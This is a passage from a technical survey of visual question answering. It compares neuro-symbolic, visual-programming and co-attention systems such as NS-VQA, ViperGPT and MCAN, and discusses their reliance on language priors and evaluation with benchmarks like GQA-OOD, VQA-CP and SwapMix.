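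A network that learns concepts only from final answers can learn the wrong ones, as when Marconato and colleagues described a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights and still makes the right decision. This did not happen on CLEVR, where NS-CL classified the objects' attributes with about 99% accuracy. Many of CLEVR's questions ask for an attribute by name, so a system that mixed up cubes and spheres would give wrong answers. NS-CL was less accurate on spatial relations, which CLEVR never asks about directly.

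For NS-CL, Mao and colleagues still designed the operations, the list of attributes and the order of the lessons themselves, and they trained the object detector on 4,000 images with labelled boxes. NS-CL also learned to identify shapes by their colour when trained directly on the version of CLEVR with restricted colours. It scored 98.9% on the swapped colours only when the networks that extract each attribute, such as ShapeOf, were trained beforehand and then kept fixed.

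NS-CL was also tested on photographs, using a subset of VQA v1 for which people had marked the relevant regions. A grammatical parser generated the programs. NS-CL did about as well as MAC and a simple classification network, so it did not show the advantage it had on CLEVR.

### Super-CLEVR changes one thing at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, compared symbolic and end-to-end systems when the test differs from the training data. They replaced CLEVR's blocks with 21 models of cars, aeroplanes and other vehicles, whose parts can have their own colours. They then made versions of the dataset that differed in one of four ways:

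- Visual complexity: the objects have plain surfaces, parts in different colours, or textures as well.
- Question redundancy: the questions contain more or fewer unnecessary details, such as "the large bus behind the cyan car" when there is only one bus.
- Concept distribution: some shapes, colours and materials are much more common than others. In the most uneven version, each colour is half as common as the one before it, so the most common makes up about half of all objects and the rarest about 0.4%.
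- Concept compositionality: certain colours go with certain shapes.

Li and colleagues trained each system on one version, tested it on the others, and measured the loss as a share of its original accuracy:

relative loss = (a − b) / a

where a is the accuracy on the version used for training and b is the accuracy on a different one. (For concept distribution, they used a slightly different calculation based on common and rare concepts.)

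| System | Accuracy without a shift | Visual complexity | Question redundancy | Concept distribution | Concept compositionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 53.3% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| mDETR | 82.4% | 9.8% | 19.1% | 36.3% | 9.5% |
| NS-CL | 89.1% | 15.6% | 0.9% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| NS-VQA | 92.8% | 17.5% | 1.7% | 20.9% | 11.4% |
| P-NSVQA | 95.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

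FiLM and mDETR are end-to-end systems. mDETR is a large pretrained network that detects the objects a text mentions. P-NSVQA is Li and colleagues' variant of NS-VQA.

The symbolic systems have their clearest advantage on question redundancy. An extra phrase adds a step to the program, and the other steps work as before. By contrast, mDETR was trained on questions full of extra details, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 66.3% when those details were removed.

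The results for concept distribution bear more directly on language priors. After training on the most uneven version, mDETR scored 90.7% on the same kind of data but 57.0% when the rare concepts became the common ones. NS-VQA fell from 92.5% to 71.3%. Li and colleagues attribute NS-VQA's smaller drop to training its parts separately, which keeps regularities in the images from mixing with regularities in the questions and answers. NS-CL, which learns its concepts from the answers, fell from 91.1% to 55.1%, slightly more than mDETR, so a symbolic executor alone was not enough to protect against uneven data.

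The symbolic systems lost more accuracy than the end-to-end ones when the images became more complex. NS-VQA fell from 95.2% to 73.1% when it was trained on plain objects and tested on textured ones. FiLM's small loss is less impressive because its accuracy was already low.

Mistakes in the table do less harm in P-NSVQA because it keeps the scene parser's probabilities. Suppose the parser gives an object a 55% chance of being a truck and a 45% chance of being a bus, and the question is what colour the bus is. NS-VQA records a truck and finds no bus. P-NSVQA keeps both possibilities, multiplies the probabilities across the steps of the program, and can still answer with that object's colour if no other object is more likely to be a bus. This reduced the loss of accuracy on every kind of shift.

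Using probabilities made almost no difference on photographs. On GQA, NS-VQA scored 39.58% and P-NSVQA, its probabilistic version, scored 39.66%. A version of NS-CL adapted to photographs scored 56.13%, and mDETR scored 61.67%. Probabilities can only help if the right description is among the likely ones, which is less certain with thousands of kinds of object than with 21 vehicles.

The advantage on question redundancy partly carried over. When Li and colleagues removed all unnecessary details from GQA's questions, mDETR lost 14.6 points, NS-VQA 7.0 and NS-CL 2.6. If these losses are from the scores above, NS-CL would score about 53.5% and mDETR 47.1%.

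### Language models can write the programs

Large language models removed the need to train a question parser. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, in which GPT-3 takes about twenty example questions with hand-written programs and generates a program for a new question without access to the image. The programs can call 20 modules, including object detectors and image-editing functions.

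In one example, the question is whether a small truck is to the left or the right of the people wearing helmets. The program locates those people, crops the part of the image to one side of them, and uses ViLT, a VQA network, to check whether the crop contains a small truck. It then answers "left" or "right" accordingly.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) works in a similar way, but the language model Codex is given a description of the available functions and can write any Python code. To work out how many muffins each child can have if they share fairly, the program finds eight muffins and two children and divides eight by two.

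Surís and colleagues argue that such programs are faithful by construction, because the answer comes directly from the intermediate results. That is true of the code, but many of the functions it calls are end-to-end models. ViperGPT's simple_query function passes a question about part of the image to BLIP-2, an early vision-language model, and llm_query passes one to GPT-3, which receives no image. VisProg uses ViLT, which was trained on VQA v2. The language priors of these models can therefore affect the answer even if the program is correct.

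Breaking a question into steps can still help a model avoid a shortcut. One question was what the real version of a toy does in winter. The best end-to-end model answered "ski", a common winter activity. ViperGPT first identified the toy as a bear and then queried what bears do in winter.

On photographs, the results compare with end-to-end models as follows (OK-VQA contains questions that need outside knowledge):

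| System | Benchmark | Score | End-to-end model without training on the benchmark | Best listed model trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | GQA (subset) | 50.5% | 47.8% (ViLT) | – |
| VisProg | NLVR2 | 62.4% | – | 76.3% |
| ViperGPT | GQA | 48.1% | 44.7% (BLIP-2) | 72.1% |
| ViperGPT | OK-VQA | 51.9% | 50.6% (Flamingo) | 58.8% |

Programs scored slightly higher than end-to-end models that had not trained on the benchmark, but well below models that had. VisProg's GQA score came from a vote among five runs, each with different examples. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, almost the same as ViLT alone.

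### BLIP-2 did most of the work in ViperGPT

*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) examined where ViperGPT's gains came from. Surís and colleagues had given ViperGPT a different set of functions for each benchmark. When Khandelwal and colleagues made all the functions available every time, ViperGPT went from leading BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 points on GQA and OK-VQA to trailing it by 0.8.

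They also removed functions. In these results, a language model judged whether each free answer was correct:

| System | VQA v2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8% | 51.1% | 59.5% | 63.5% |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 63.9% | 52.6% | 57.1% | 61.7% |
| ViperGPT, BLIP-2 as the only function | 61.0% | 45.5% | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 44.9% |

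With BLIP-2 as its only function, ViperGPT kept most of its accuracy. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 does most of the work.

ViperGPT also did surprisingly well without BLIP-2, its only means of describing an image in words. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the other functions made up for the loss. But these include a language model that can answer from the wording of a question, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing. The result also depends on the scoring method. By the usual comparison with ten human answers, removing BLIP-2 reduced the OK-VQA score from 37.2% to 7.7%. Khandelwal and colleagues prefer to have a language model judge the answers because exact matching rejects good answers in different words, such as "riding a horse" for "horseback riding".

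Code was also not clearly better than plain language for breaking questions into parts. In another experiment, a language model generated a series of follow-up questions in English for BLIP-2 to answer. This method reached 92% of the accuracy of a comparable version of ViperGPT on questions with free-form answers. It did better than ViperGPT on multiple-choice questions, by 17% on the science benchmark ScienceQA.

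### Right answers from wrong programs

Wrong programs remained a problem. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 of VisProg's GQA results by hand and found that incorrect programs, the most common source of error, affected 16% of them. *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of the programs behind correct answers on visual reasoning benchmarks were wrong. REINFORCE can't be the cause in systems that simply prompt a language model, but a benchmark that checks only the final answer has the same weakness as the reward, because it accepts wrong programs that produce right answers.

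Panagopoulou and colleagues used unit tests, a standard way of checking software. For each question, their method creates new images with known answers and checks whether the program gives those answers. A program that answers "yes" by luck on the original image should fail on an image for which the answer is "no". The tests reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40% and improved performance by 11.4%.

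A logically correct program can also fail because it uses a module for something the module can't do. The language model can't reliably predict when this will happen. *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) gives the example of a detector that can find a "white mug" but has trouble with a "microwaveable mug".

According to *PropTest* (2024), some systems use an end-to-end model's answer when a program crashes. This raises the score, but those answers did not come from a program. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, between 12% and 18% of ViperGPT's programs for multiple-choice questions crashed.

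### Newer systems write their own tools

Like NS-VQA, VisProg is limited by its fixed set of operations. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) notes that VisProg needs a new module for each new type of question. The paper's system instead uses a small set of general image operations, with written advice on when to use them.

*From Structure to Synergy* (2026) describes two other recent systems. In Visual Sketchpad, a vision-language model writes code to draw sketches as intermediate steps, and in PyVision, a model writes and runs its own tools. According to *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026), this approach helps with complex geometry and documents, but general-purpose code can hide an image's layout behind variables and loops. The paper proposes SVG, a text format for drawings, because it states the position and size of each shape explicitly.

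Some researchers have kept closer to the original design. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) has a model write formal programs over sets of objects so that people can check each step. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) adds training to VisProg. It starts with programs that make one call to a vision model and works up to programs that make four, using photographs from GQA, NLVR2 and Open Images.

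*Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) gives vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL a "perception program", which presents visual cues in a form that a language model can use. The model then reasons from these cues itself. This resembles NS-VQA, except that a language model, which can learn answer statistics, replaces code that could not. According to the paper, several of the best earlier results on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, came from methods without tools.

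The separation is also weaker in systems like PyVision. GPT-3 and Codex wrote programs without access to the image, and the programs produced the answers. In PyVision, a single model receives the image, writes the code, reads the output and gives the answer. It can use the code to check a detail, but can also ignore the result and answer from the question alone.

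## Does modular co-attention separate perception from reasoning?

Symbolic systems such as NS-VQA use code for the reasoning, but most VQA systems use one trainable network that combines the image and the question by attention. *Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these networks from before large-scale pretraining, the Modular Co-Attention Network (MCAN). MCAN is built from two kinds of attention unit and, despite its name, only slightly resembles a module network.

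### Attention is a weighted average

Attention combines several sets of features into one, giving more weight to those that match what the network is looking for. MCAN uses the version from the Transformer, a network designed for machine translation. Each item, such as an image region, has a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. The key determines how well the item matches a query, and the value is what the item contributes to the result:

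attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the query, the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and d is the length of the query. The network multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a photograph shows a green banana on a yellow tablecloth next to a white cup, and the question "What color is the banana?" produces the query (2, 1, 0, 1). Then d is 4, and the scores are divided by 2:

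| Region | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value (yellow, green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0, 1) |
| Tablecloth | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (1, 0) |
| Cup | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |

The banana's weight is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.844. The weighted values add up to (0.114, 0.844), which is mostly green with a little yellow from the tablecloth. In a real network, training determines how to compute the queries, keys and values, and the numbers have no labels like "yellow".

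The attention weights add up to 1 even if nothing matches. If the photograph had no banana, the tablecloth and the cup would share all the weight, whereas a filter in NS-VQA would return an empty list.

Co-attention weights the words of the question as well as the regions of the image. The first co-attention models computed one set of weights for the words and another for the regions. Later ones, such as BAN (bilinear attention network), related every word to every region. Yu and colleagues noticed that adding layers to these models barely helped, and suspected this was because the models did not relate words to other words or regions to other regions.

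### How MCAN answers a question

An object detector first proposes between 10 and 100 regions of the image and describes each with 2,048 numbers. The detector was trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and does not change while MCAN trains. MCAN takes up to 14 words of the question and looks up a pretrained vector for each. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words in order, then outputs 512 numbers for each word.

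The rest of the network consists mainly of two kinds of unit. In a self-attention unit, the queries, keys and values all come from the same set, so each word receives a weighted mixture of all the words' features, or each region receives a weighted mixture of all the regions' features. In a guided-attention unit, the queries come from the regions and the keys and values come from the words, so each region receives a weighted mixture of the words' features, the reverse of the banana example. Both kinds of unit run eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, add the resulting mixture to the original features, and process the sum further.

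Yu and colleagues compared three ways of combining the units into a layer, using a single layer and the validation questions of VQA v2:

| Units in the layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guided attention only | 64.8% |
| Guided attention, and self-attention for words | 65.2% |
| Guided attention, and self-attention for words and regions | 65.4% |

They also tried layers that passed information from the regions to the words, but these performed worse. In all the versions they kept, information flows from the question to the image features and never back.

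The layers can be arranged in two ways. With stacking, each layer passes its word and region features to the next. In the encoder-decoder arrangement, the words first go through all their self-attention units, and every guided-attention unit then uses the final word features. With two layers, stacking scored 66.1% and the encoder-decoder 66.2%. With six, they scored 66.8% and 67.2%, and adding two more layers helped neither. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to stacking's use of early word features, which are less accurate and can misdirect the guided attention.

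Going from one layer to six added 1.8 points. Pretrained word vectors added almost as much. The six-layer network scored 67.0% with them and 65.6% without them.

After the last layer, MCAN computes a weighted average of the region features, x̃, and another of the word features, ỹ. It then fuses the two:

z = LayerNorm(W_x x̃ + W_y ỹ)

W_x and W_y are learned matrices, and LayerNorm rescales the result. A final layer scores each of 3,129 common answers. The best single model reached 70.63% on test-dev, one of the official VQA v2 test sets, after training on additional questions. BAN reached 69.52% and the simpler attention network UpDn 65.32%.

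### The units have no assigned functions

In a module network, modules such as "find" and "count" are meant to do different jobs, and each question has its own layout of modules. MCAN instead sends every question through the same sequence of units. It is "modular" in that its designers can combine and repeat two standard parts, but the design doesn't assign any unit the task of finding or comparing objects.

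The units may still specialise during training. For a question about how many sheep are visible, Yu and colleagues found that the first self-attention unit for words gave large weights to "how" and "see", and they describe it as a question-type classifier. The last self-attention unit for words focused on "sheep", and the last one for regions gave the largest weights to the three sheep in the picture. But they inferred these roles from a few examples, and did not test how the answer changes if a unit no longer performs its inferred role.

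Perception is separate only in that the detector is fixed. Training on questions and answers cannot change the detector's output, so it cannot recover an object that the detector missed. Some of the work after the detector is still perceptual, however. Detectors often propose several overlapping regions for one object, and a system has to recognise the duplicates before it can count. NS-VQA's scene parser does this kind of work before any reasoning starts, whereas MCAN seems to do it in the same attention layers that work out the answer. With six layers, adding self-attention for regions raised accuracy on number questions by 4.5 points, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the network learns to discount duplicates from the visual features alone.

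### The question reaches the answer by two routes

The fusion step gives the question a direct path to the answer, as in the first module networks. Apart from a division by the standard deviation inside LayerNorm, everything between the two vectors and the final scores is additive. The score of an answer a, before MCAN converts it to a probability, therefore has the form

score(a) = (I_a + Q_a) / s + c_a

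where I_a is the contribution of the image vector x̃, Q_a is the contribution of the question vector ỹ, s is the standard deviation, and c_a does not depend on the input. No unit passes information from the regions to the words, so Q_a is the same for every image. MCAN effectively contains a question-only network and adds its output to the rest.

Suppose that for "What color is the banana?", Q_a is 3 for "yellow" and 1 for "green", and c_a is the same for both. MCAN will answer "green" only if the image vector adds over 2 more to the score for "green" than to the score for "yellow".

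Removing ỹ from the fusion would not fully stop language priors from influencing the answer. Guided attention adds word features to the region features, so x̃ can also encode the usual colour.

MCAN's design allows it to answer from the question alone. Measuring how often it does so requires tests in which the usual answer is wrong.

### Rare answers cost MCAN about seven points

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a benchmark built from GQA, whose questions were generated by a program from scene graphs. GQA-OOD leaves the training set unchanged and separates test questions with frequent answers from those with rare ones. Whether an answer is rare depends on the context, since red is common for roses but not for violets.

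GQA already sorts its questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of roses. Kervadec and colleagues kept the groups with uneven answers, meaning those where the entropy of the answers was less than 0.9 times the highest possible with that many different answers. Within each group, they counted an answer as rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

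Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, and the answer is "red" for 70, "white" for 15, "yellow" for 10 and "pink" for 5. The entropy is 1.32 bits out of a possible 2, a ratio of 0.66, so the group stays. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, so the limit is 30. Only "red" exceeds it and counts as frequent, while the other three answers count as rare.

| System | All | Frequent answers | Rare answers |
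|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 30.7% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| UpDn | 46.4% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| BAN | 50.2% | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| MCAN | 50.8% | 53.4% | 46.5% |
| MMN | 52.7% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| LXMERT | 54.6% | 57.7% | 49.8% |

(MMN, the Meta Module Network, combines a module network with attention layers like MCAN's.)

MCAN clearly uses the image, since it scored 22.5 points more than the question-only network on rare answers and 18.6 points more on frequent ones. But its co-attention did not make it less dependent on frequent answers than UpDn. The difference between scores on frequent and rare answers was 6.9 points for MCAN and 7.0 for UpDn.

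The gap grows as the definition of "rare" becomes stricter. On the rarest answers, the ordinary models were about 30 points less accurate than they were overall. The exception was a small transformer that received GQA's correct object labels instead of a detector's features. Its accuracy hardly changed with the rarity of the answer. Kervadec and colleagues take this as evidence that a model with perfect visual input can learn to reason with much less dependence on dataset biases. If so, attention layers rely on the usual answers largely because the visual features are unreliable, and the usual answer is the best guess when the features are unclear.

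The researchers also checked that their measure responds to bias by training UpDn on GQA's balanced questions and, separately, on its original, less balanced ones. Training on the less balanced questions lowered overall accuracy only from 60.7% to 59.8%, but accuracy on the rarest answers fell from 24.6% to 18.3%.

### Reversed priors and shuffled words

On VQA-CP v2, where the usual answers become rare, MCAN loses far more. Kervadec and colleagues report 66.1% on VQA v2 and 42.5% on VQA-CP v2, and *Estimating semantic structure for the VQA answer space* (2020) gives the same VQA-CP figure. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, trained MCAN separately and broke down the scores:

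| System and test | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, VQA v2 | 68.65% | 85.91% | 51.05% | 60.17% |
| MCAN, VQA-CP v2 | 43.73% | 42.60% | 15.69% | 52.02% |
| UpDn, VQA-CP v2 | 41.53% | 42.91% | 13.56% | 48.55% |
| Question-only, VQA-CP v2 | 21.37% | 41.01% | 12.14% | 13.61% |

On yes/no questions, MCAN did barely better than a question-only network. On "other" questions, it kept most of its accuracy and beat the question-only network by 38 points. One possible explanation is that the fusion step is additive. A yes/no question has two plausible answers, and a strong preference for one can outweigh what the image contributes. For a question about an object or an action, the preference is usually spread over many answers.

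To test how much MCAN depends on word order, Peng and colleagues also shuffled the words in each VQA v2 question at random, so that "what color is the flower?" could become "the flower color is what?" MCAN still scored 59.17%, and it kept 82.6% of the answers it had got right before the shuffle, compared with 70.8% for UpDn.

A person could often answer a shuffled question too, so this is not necessarily a fault. But word order matters in "Is the cup to the left of the plate?", and a system that uses the question's structure to combine what it perceives should fail when the words are shuffled. The result suggests that most of MCAN's score on VQA v2 doesn't require following that structure. It cannot show whether MCAN could follow the structure when a question requires it.

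Training on shuffled questions raised MCAN's score on VQA-CP v2 by five points, to 48.79%. As with the training methods developed for VQA-CP, most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.60% to 55.79%. On "other" questions it rose by less than half a point.

### Shortcuts that use both words and objects

GQA-OOD and VQA-CP both define the usual answer from the question alone. Co-attention relates words to image regions, so it could also be good at learning shortcuts that combine the two, such as the link between rackets and "tennis". VQA-CE, the set of counterexamples from *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, tests for these shortcuts.

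To build it, the researchers recorded which words, detected objects and answer occurred together in each VQA v2 training example. A data-mining program then found about 1.12 million rules, each using words, objects or both to predict an answer correctly at least 30% of the time. Roughly 90% of the rules use both. At least one matching rule gives the right answer to each of the 147,681 easy questions, while every matching rule gives a wrong answer to the 63,298 counterexamples.

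The paper did not test MCAN, but it tested similar networks:

| System | All questions | Easy questions | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 44.12% | 58.61% | 11.59% |
| UpDn | 63.52% | 76.69% | 33.91% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 77.65% | 32.91% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 80.50% | 39.24% |

(The figures differ a little from those for the version of the test that uses human object labels.)

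BLOCK combines the question and the image in a more complex way than UpDn. It scored slightly higher overall but a point lower on the counterexamples, so its advantage came entirely from questions that the rules could answer. ViLBERT, a transformer pretrained on captioned images before training on VQA v2, improved on both scores. It is the closest of the three to MCAN in design, but its pretraining could account for the gain, so the result doesn't show how MCAN would do.

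Some of the rules matched the networks' behaviour exactly. One rule predicts "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. That answer was correct for 87.3% of the 55 validation questions that matched the rule. UpDn and ViLBERT both answered "surfing" to all 55, including those where it was wrong.

### Changing irrelevant objects changes MCAN's answers

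A more direct test of grounding keeps the question the same and changes a part of the image that should not matter. *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this with MCAN on GQA. GQA lists the reasoning steps for each question and the objects they involve, so the researchers could identify the irrelevant objects. They replaced the features of one irrelevant object at a time with those of another object from the dataset. Up to ten replacements were of a similar kind, such as a car for a bus, and up to ten were the same kind of object with different attributes, such as a yellow bus for a red one.

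MCAN originally answered 70.55% of the questions correctly. For 45.05% of these, at least one swap changed the answer. Only 38.77% of all questions were answered correctly at first and kept the same answer after every swap.

This test is strict because a question fails if even one altered version of its image changes the answer, and an image with 20 irrelevant objects has up to 400 altered versions. If each version independently had a 0.15% chance of changing the answer, about 45% of the questions would fail. Halving the number of swaps would then reduce the failures to about 26%, but in the experiment they fell only to 38.1%. The changes therefore seem to be concentrated in questions for which MCAN's answer depends strongly on the surroundings.

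As on GQA-OOD, the quality of perception made a large difference. When Gupta and colleagues trained MCAN on the correct object names and attributes instead of the detector's features, its accuracy rose to 90.34%, and the share of correct answers that a swap could change fell to 16.40%. Even then, in one case, MCAN's answer about the colour of a pair of shorts switched from grey to green when a blue signboard in the background was changed to green. In the banana example, attention similarly let through some information about the yellow tablecloth.

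Training with random swaps made MCAN more robust, reducing the share of changeable answers to 26.94%, but also reduced ordinary accuracy to 61.04%. So part of MCAN's score on GQA seems to have come from associations between the answer and irrelevant objects.

### Attention maps are weak evidence of what a model used

A map of attention weights that highlights the right object in an image can make sense to people without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Reich and colleagues call these two properties of an explanation plausibility and faithfulness. Yu and colleagues write that such maps can explain MCAN's reasoning process well, but a map's plausibility doesn't show that it is faithful.

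One reason is that an item's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. In the banana example, the cup's value is (0, 0), so it would add nothing to the result even with a large weight. Another is that MCAN produces 144 maps for every question (six layers, three attention units per layer and eight heads per unit), so choosing one that looks sensible afterwards proves little. Also, by the last layer, the features in one region's position include information from other regions and from the question, so a large weight there doesn't mean that the network used what the detector found in that place.

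Reich and colleagues compared attention with other measures of object importance on UpDn, which has only one attention step over the image. They ranked the objects in GQA images by each measure and scored how well the top of each ranking matched the relevant objects. For the questions that UpDn answered in a well-grounded way, the match was 60.9% using attention, 29.8% using the drop in the answer's score when each object was removed, and 10.4% using a gradient-based method. The match therefore depended heavily on the measure. The attention maps did carry some information, since their match was only 26.6% for the poorly grounded questions.

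Comparing the model's attention maps with human ones doesn't settle the question either. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), the maps of the most accurate model at the time had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human maps, while maps of what is generally conspicuous in an image, computed without the question, reached 0.49. In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017), different people's maps correlated with one another at 0.623, and a network trained to imitate human maps reached 0.668. A network can therefore learn to match human attention as a separate task, and a model's answers may not depend on the regions its maps highlight. Training HINT and SCR on human maps improved their VQA-CP scores no more than training them on random ones.

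Attention maps are more useful for finding possible causes of errors. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) found that different models tend to be distracted by similar objects that do not distract people. Researchers can then remove or swap such an object to test whether it caused the wrong answer.

### What pretrained transformers kept

LXMERT, published in the same year as MCAN, has a similar architecture. It also gets its regions from a separately trained detector. One encoder relates the regions to each other, a second relates the words to each other, and a third relates words and regions. Unlike MCAN, it passes information in both directions, so the word features also depend on the image. The larger difference is that LXMERT is pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, with tasks such as filling in hidden words and objects.

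On GQA-OOD, LXMERT scored 3.3 points higher than MCAN on rare answers and 4.3 points higher on frequent ones, so pretraining did not narrow the gap between rare and frequent answers. In the SwapMix experiment, swaps changed only 10.10% of LXMERT's correct answers, but Gupta and colleagues advise caution because LXMERT had seen the test images during pretraining. When both models trained on correct object labels instead, swaps changed 18.85% of LXMERT's correct answers, a slightly higher share than for MCAN.

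Current vision-language models still use the same attention formula. Many have replaced the object detector with a general image encoder and place the image features and the words in a single sequence, where one kind of attention unit can relate any item to those before it. The question can still influence the answer independently of the image, but it now does so through a language model trained on far more text than the questions in any VQA dataset.

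## How can one tell whether a score comes from perception or from reasoning?

An ordinary accuracy score can't separate perception from reasoning, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the system misread the image or combined correct observations wrongly. To tell them apart, researchers hold one part fixed and vary the other. When MCAN received correct object labels instead of a detector's features, its accuracy on GQA rose by about 20 points, so many of its earlier mistakes came from poor perception.

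### GQA supplies a scene graph and a program for each question

For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs. They started by cleaning up Visual Genome's human annotations into scene graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in a photograph with their positions and attributes, such as "red" or "wooden", and links pairs of objects by relations, such as "on" or "holding".

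A question generator follows these links and fills in templates, some of which come from people's questions in VQA v1. Each question comes with a program for answering it. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and looks up the apple's colour.

Hudson and Manning also used the programs to define GQA's narrow groups of questions, and discarded many questions with common answers, leaving 1.7 million in the balanced version. They kept the answers in the same order of frequency, so if red was the most common colour for apples before, it still is. They think guessing is legitimate when there is no other information, and that a test like VQA-CP may unfairly penalise models for learning what the world is like.

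| Measure | Question-only network | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 41.07% | 54.06% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy, binary questions | 61.90% | 71.23% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy, open questions | 22.69% | 38.91% | 87.4% |
| Consistency | 68.68% | 81.59% | 98.4% |
| Plausibility | 87.30% | 84.48% | 97.2% |

Binary questions ask for yes or no, or for a choice between two named options. Consistency is a system's accuracy on questions whose answers follow from those it has already answered correctly. If it correctly answers that an apple is green, for example, it should answer "no" to "Is the apple red?" Plausibility is the share of its answers that occur at least once with the question's subject in the dataset, so "purple" is implausible for an apple.

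The question-only network had a higher plausibility score than MAC, since a usual answer is always plausible. This network was also consistent more than two thirds of the time. Neither measure can show by itself that a system used the image.

### A question becomes a logical formula

Amizadeh and colleagues used GQA's programs to build a system in which only perception is learned. They translate each program into first-order logic, which makes statements about objects using "and", "not", "there is" and "for all". "Is there a red cube?" becomes

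∃X: red(X) ∧ cube(X)

or "there is an object X that is red and is a cube". A neural network looks at the detector's features for each object and estimates the probability that a word such as "red" applies to it. Another network does the same for relations between two objects. Fixed rules then combine the probabilities. In these rules, α(x) is the probability that object x satisfies the part of the formula processed so far, and it starts at 1 for every object:

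| Rule | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Filter by "red" | α(x) × P(x is red) |
| Negation | 1 − α(x) |
| Relate by "left of" | 1 − Πⱼ (1 − P(x is left of yⱼ) × α(yⱼ)) |
| There is | 1 − Πᵢ (1 − α(xᵢ)) |
| For all | Πᵢ α(xᵢ) |
| There is no | Πᵢ (1 − α(xᵢ)) |

The symbol Π means multiplying over all objects. (The relate rule is shown for "left of some y". For "left of every y", the product of the terms P × α replaces the whole expression.)

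Suppose an image contains three objects:

| Object | P(red) | P(cube) | P(red cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Two filters multiply the first two columns to give the last one. The probability that there is no red cube is 0.28 × 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.23, so the probability that there is at least one is about 0.77. With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers "yes".

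Now suppose the question is whether there is a red cube to the left of a sphere. If object 3 is the only possible sphere, with a probability of 0.8, and object 1 is to its left with a probability of 0.9, the relate rule gives object 1 a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Filtering by "red" and "cube" multiplies this by another 0.72, which lowers it to 0.52.

For an open question, the system turns each plausible answer into a yes/no question and picks the answer with the highest probability. "What color is the chair?" becomes "Is the chair red?", "Is the chair blue?" and so on.

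Like NS-VQA's code, these rules have no trainable parameters, so they can't learn which answers are common. But they assume that the probabilities for different objects are independent, and this assumption can fail when a detector outlines the same object twice. If each outline has a 0.4 probability of being a red cube, the rules calculate the probability of at least one red cube as 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", although there is only one possible red cube.

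### Logic scores 96% with a perfect description of the image

With the ground-truth scene graphs and programs, the logic correctly answered 96% of GQA's validation questions. Amizadeh and colleagues inspected the remaining 4% and found that almost all involved errors in the graphs or programs.

This confirms that the rules work, but it is not surprising, because the same graphs and programs produced the expected answers. That also explains how the logic could do better than people, who had to look at the photographs and scored 89.3% on GQA's test questions.

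When the probabilities came from detector features instead, accuracy fell to 51.86% on a different set of GQA questions, even with the correct programs. Replacing those programs with the output of a trained question parser lowered accuracy only slightly, to 51.45%. So nearly all of the loss came from perception. GQA's questions are easy to parse because they were generated from templates, and questions written by people would probably cause more parsing errors.

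*Graphhopper* (2021) makes the same kind of comparison. It tests a system that moves from object to object through a scene graph, first on GQA's human-made graphs and then on graphs that a network generated from the photographs.

### The questions that logic gets wrong form the hard set

Amizadeh and colleagues used the logic with detector features to divide the test questions into easy and hard sets. If the logic answers a question correctly, they consider the features sufficient and call the question easy. If it fails, they conclude that the features lack some of the information needed and call the question hard. A model that answers hard questions from the same features must be making up for imperfect perception, so they treat its success on these questions as a measure of its reasoning.

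They tested MAC and LXMERT, which both received the same detector features as the logic:

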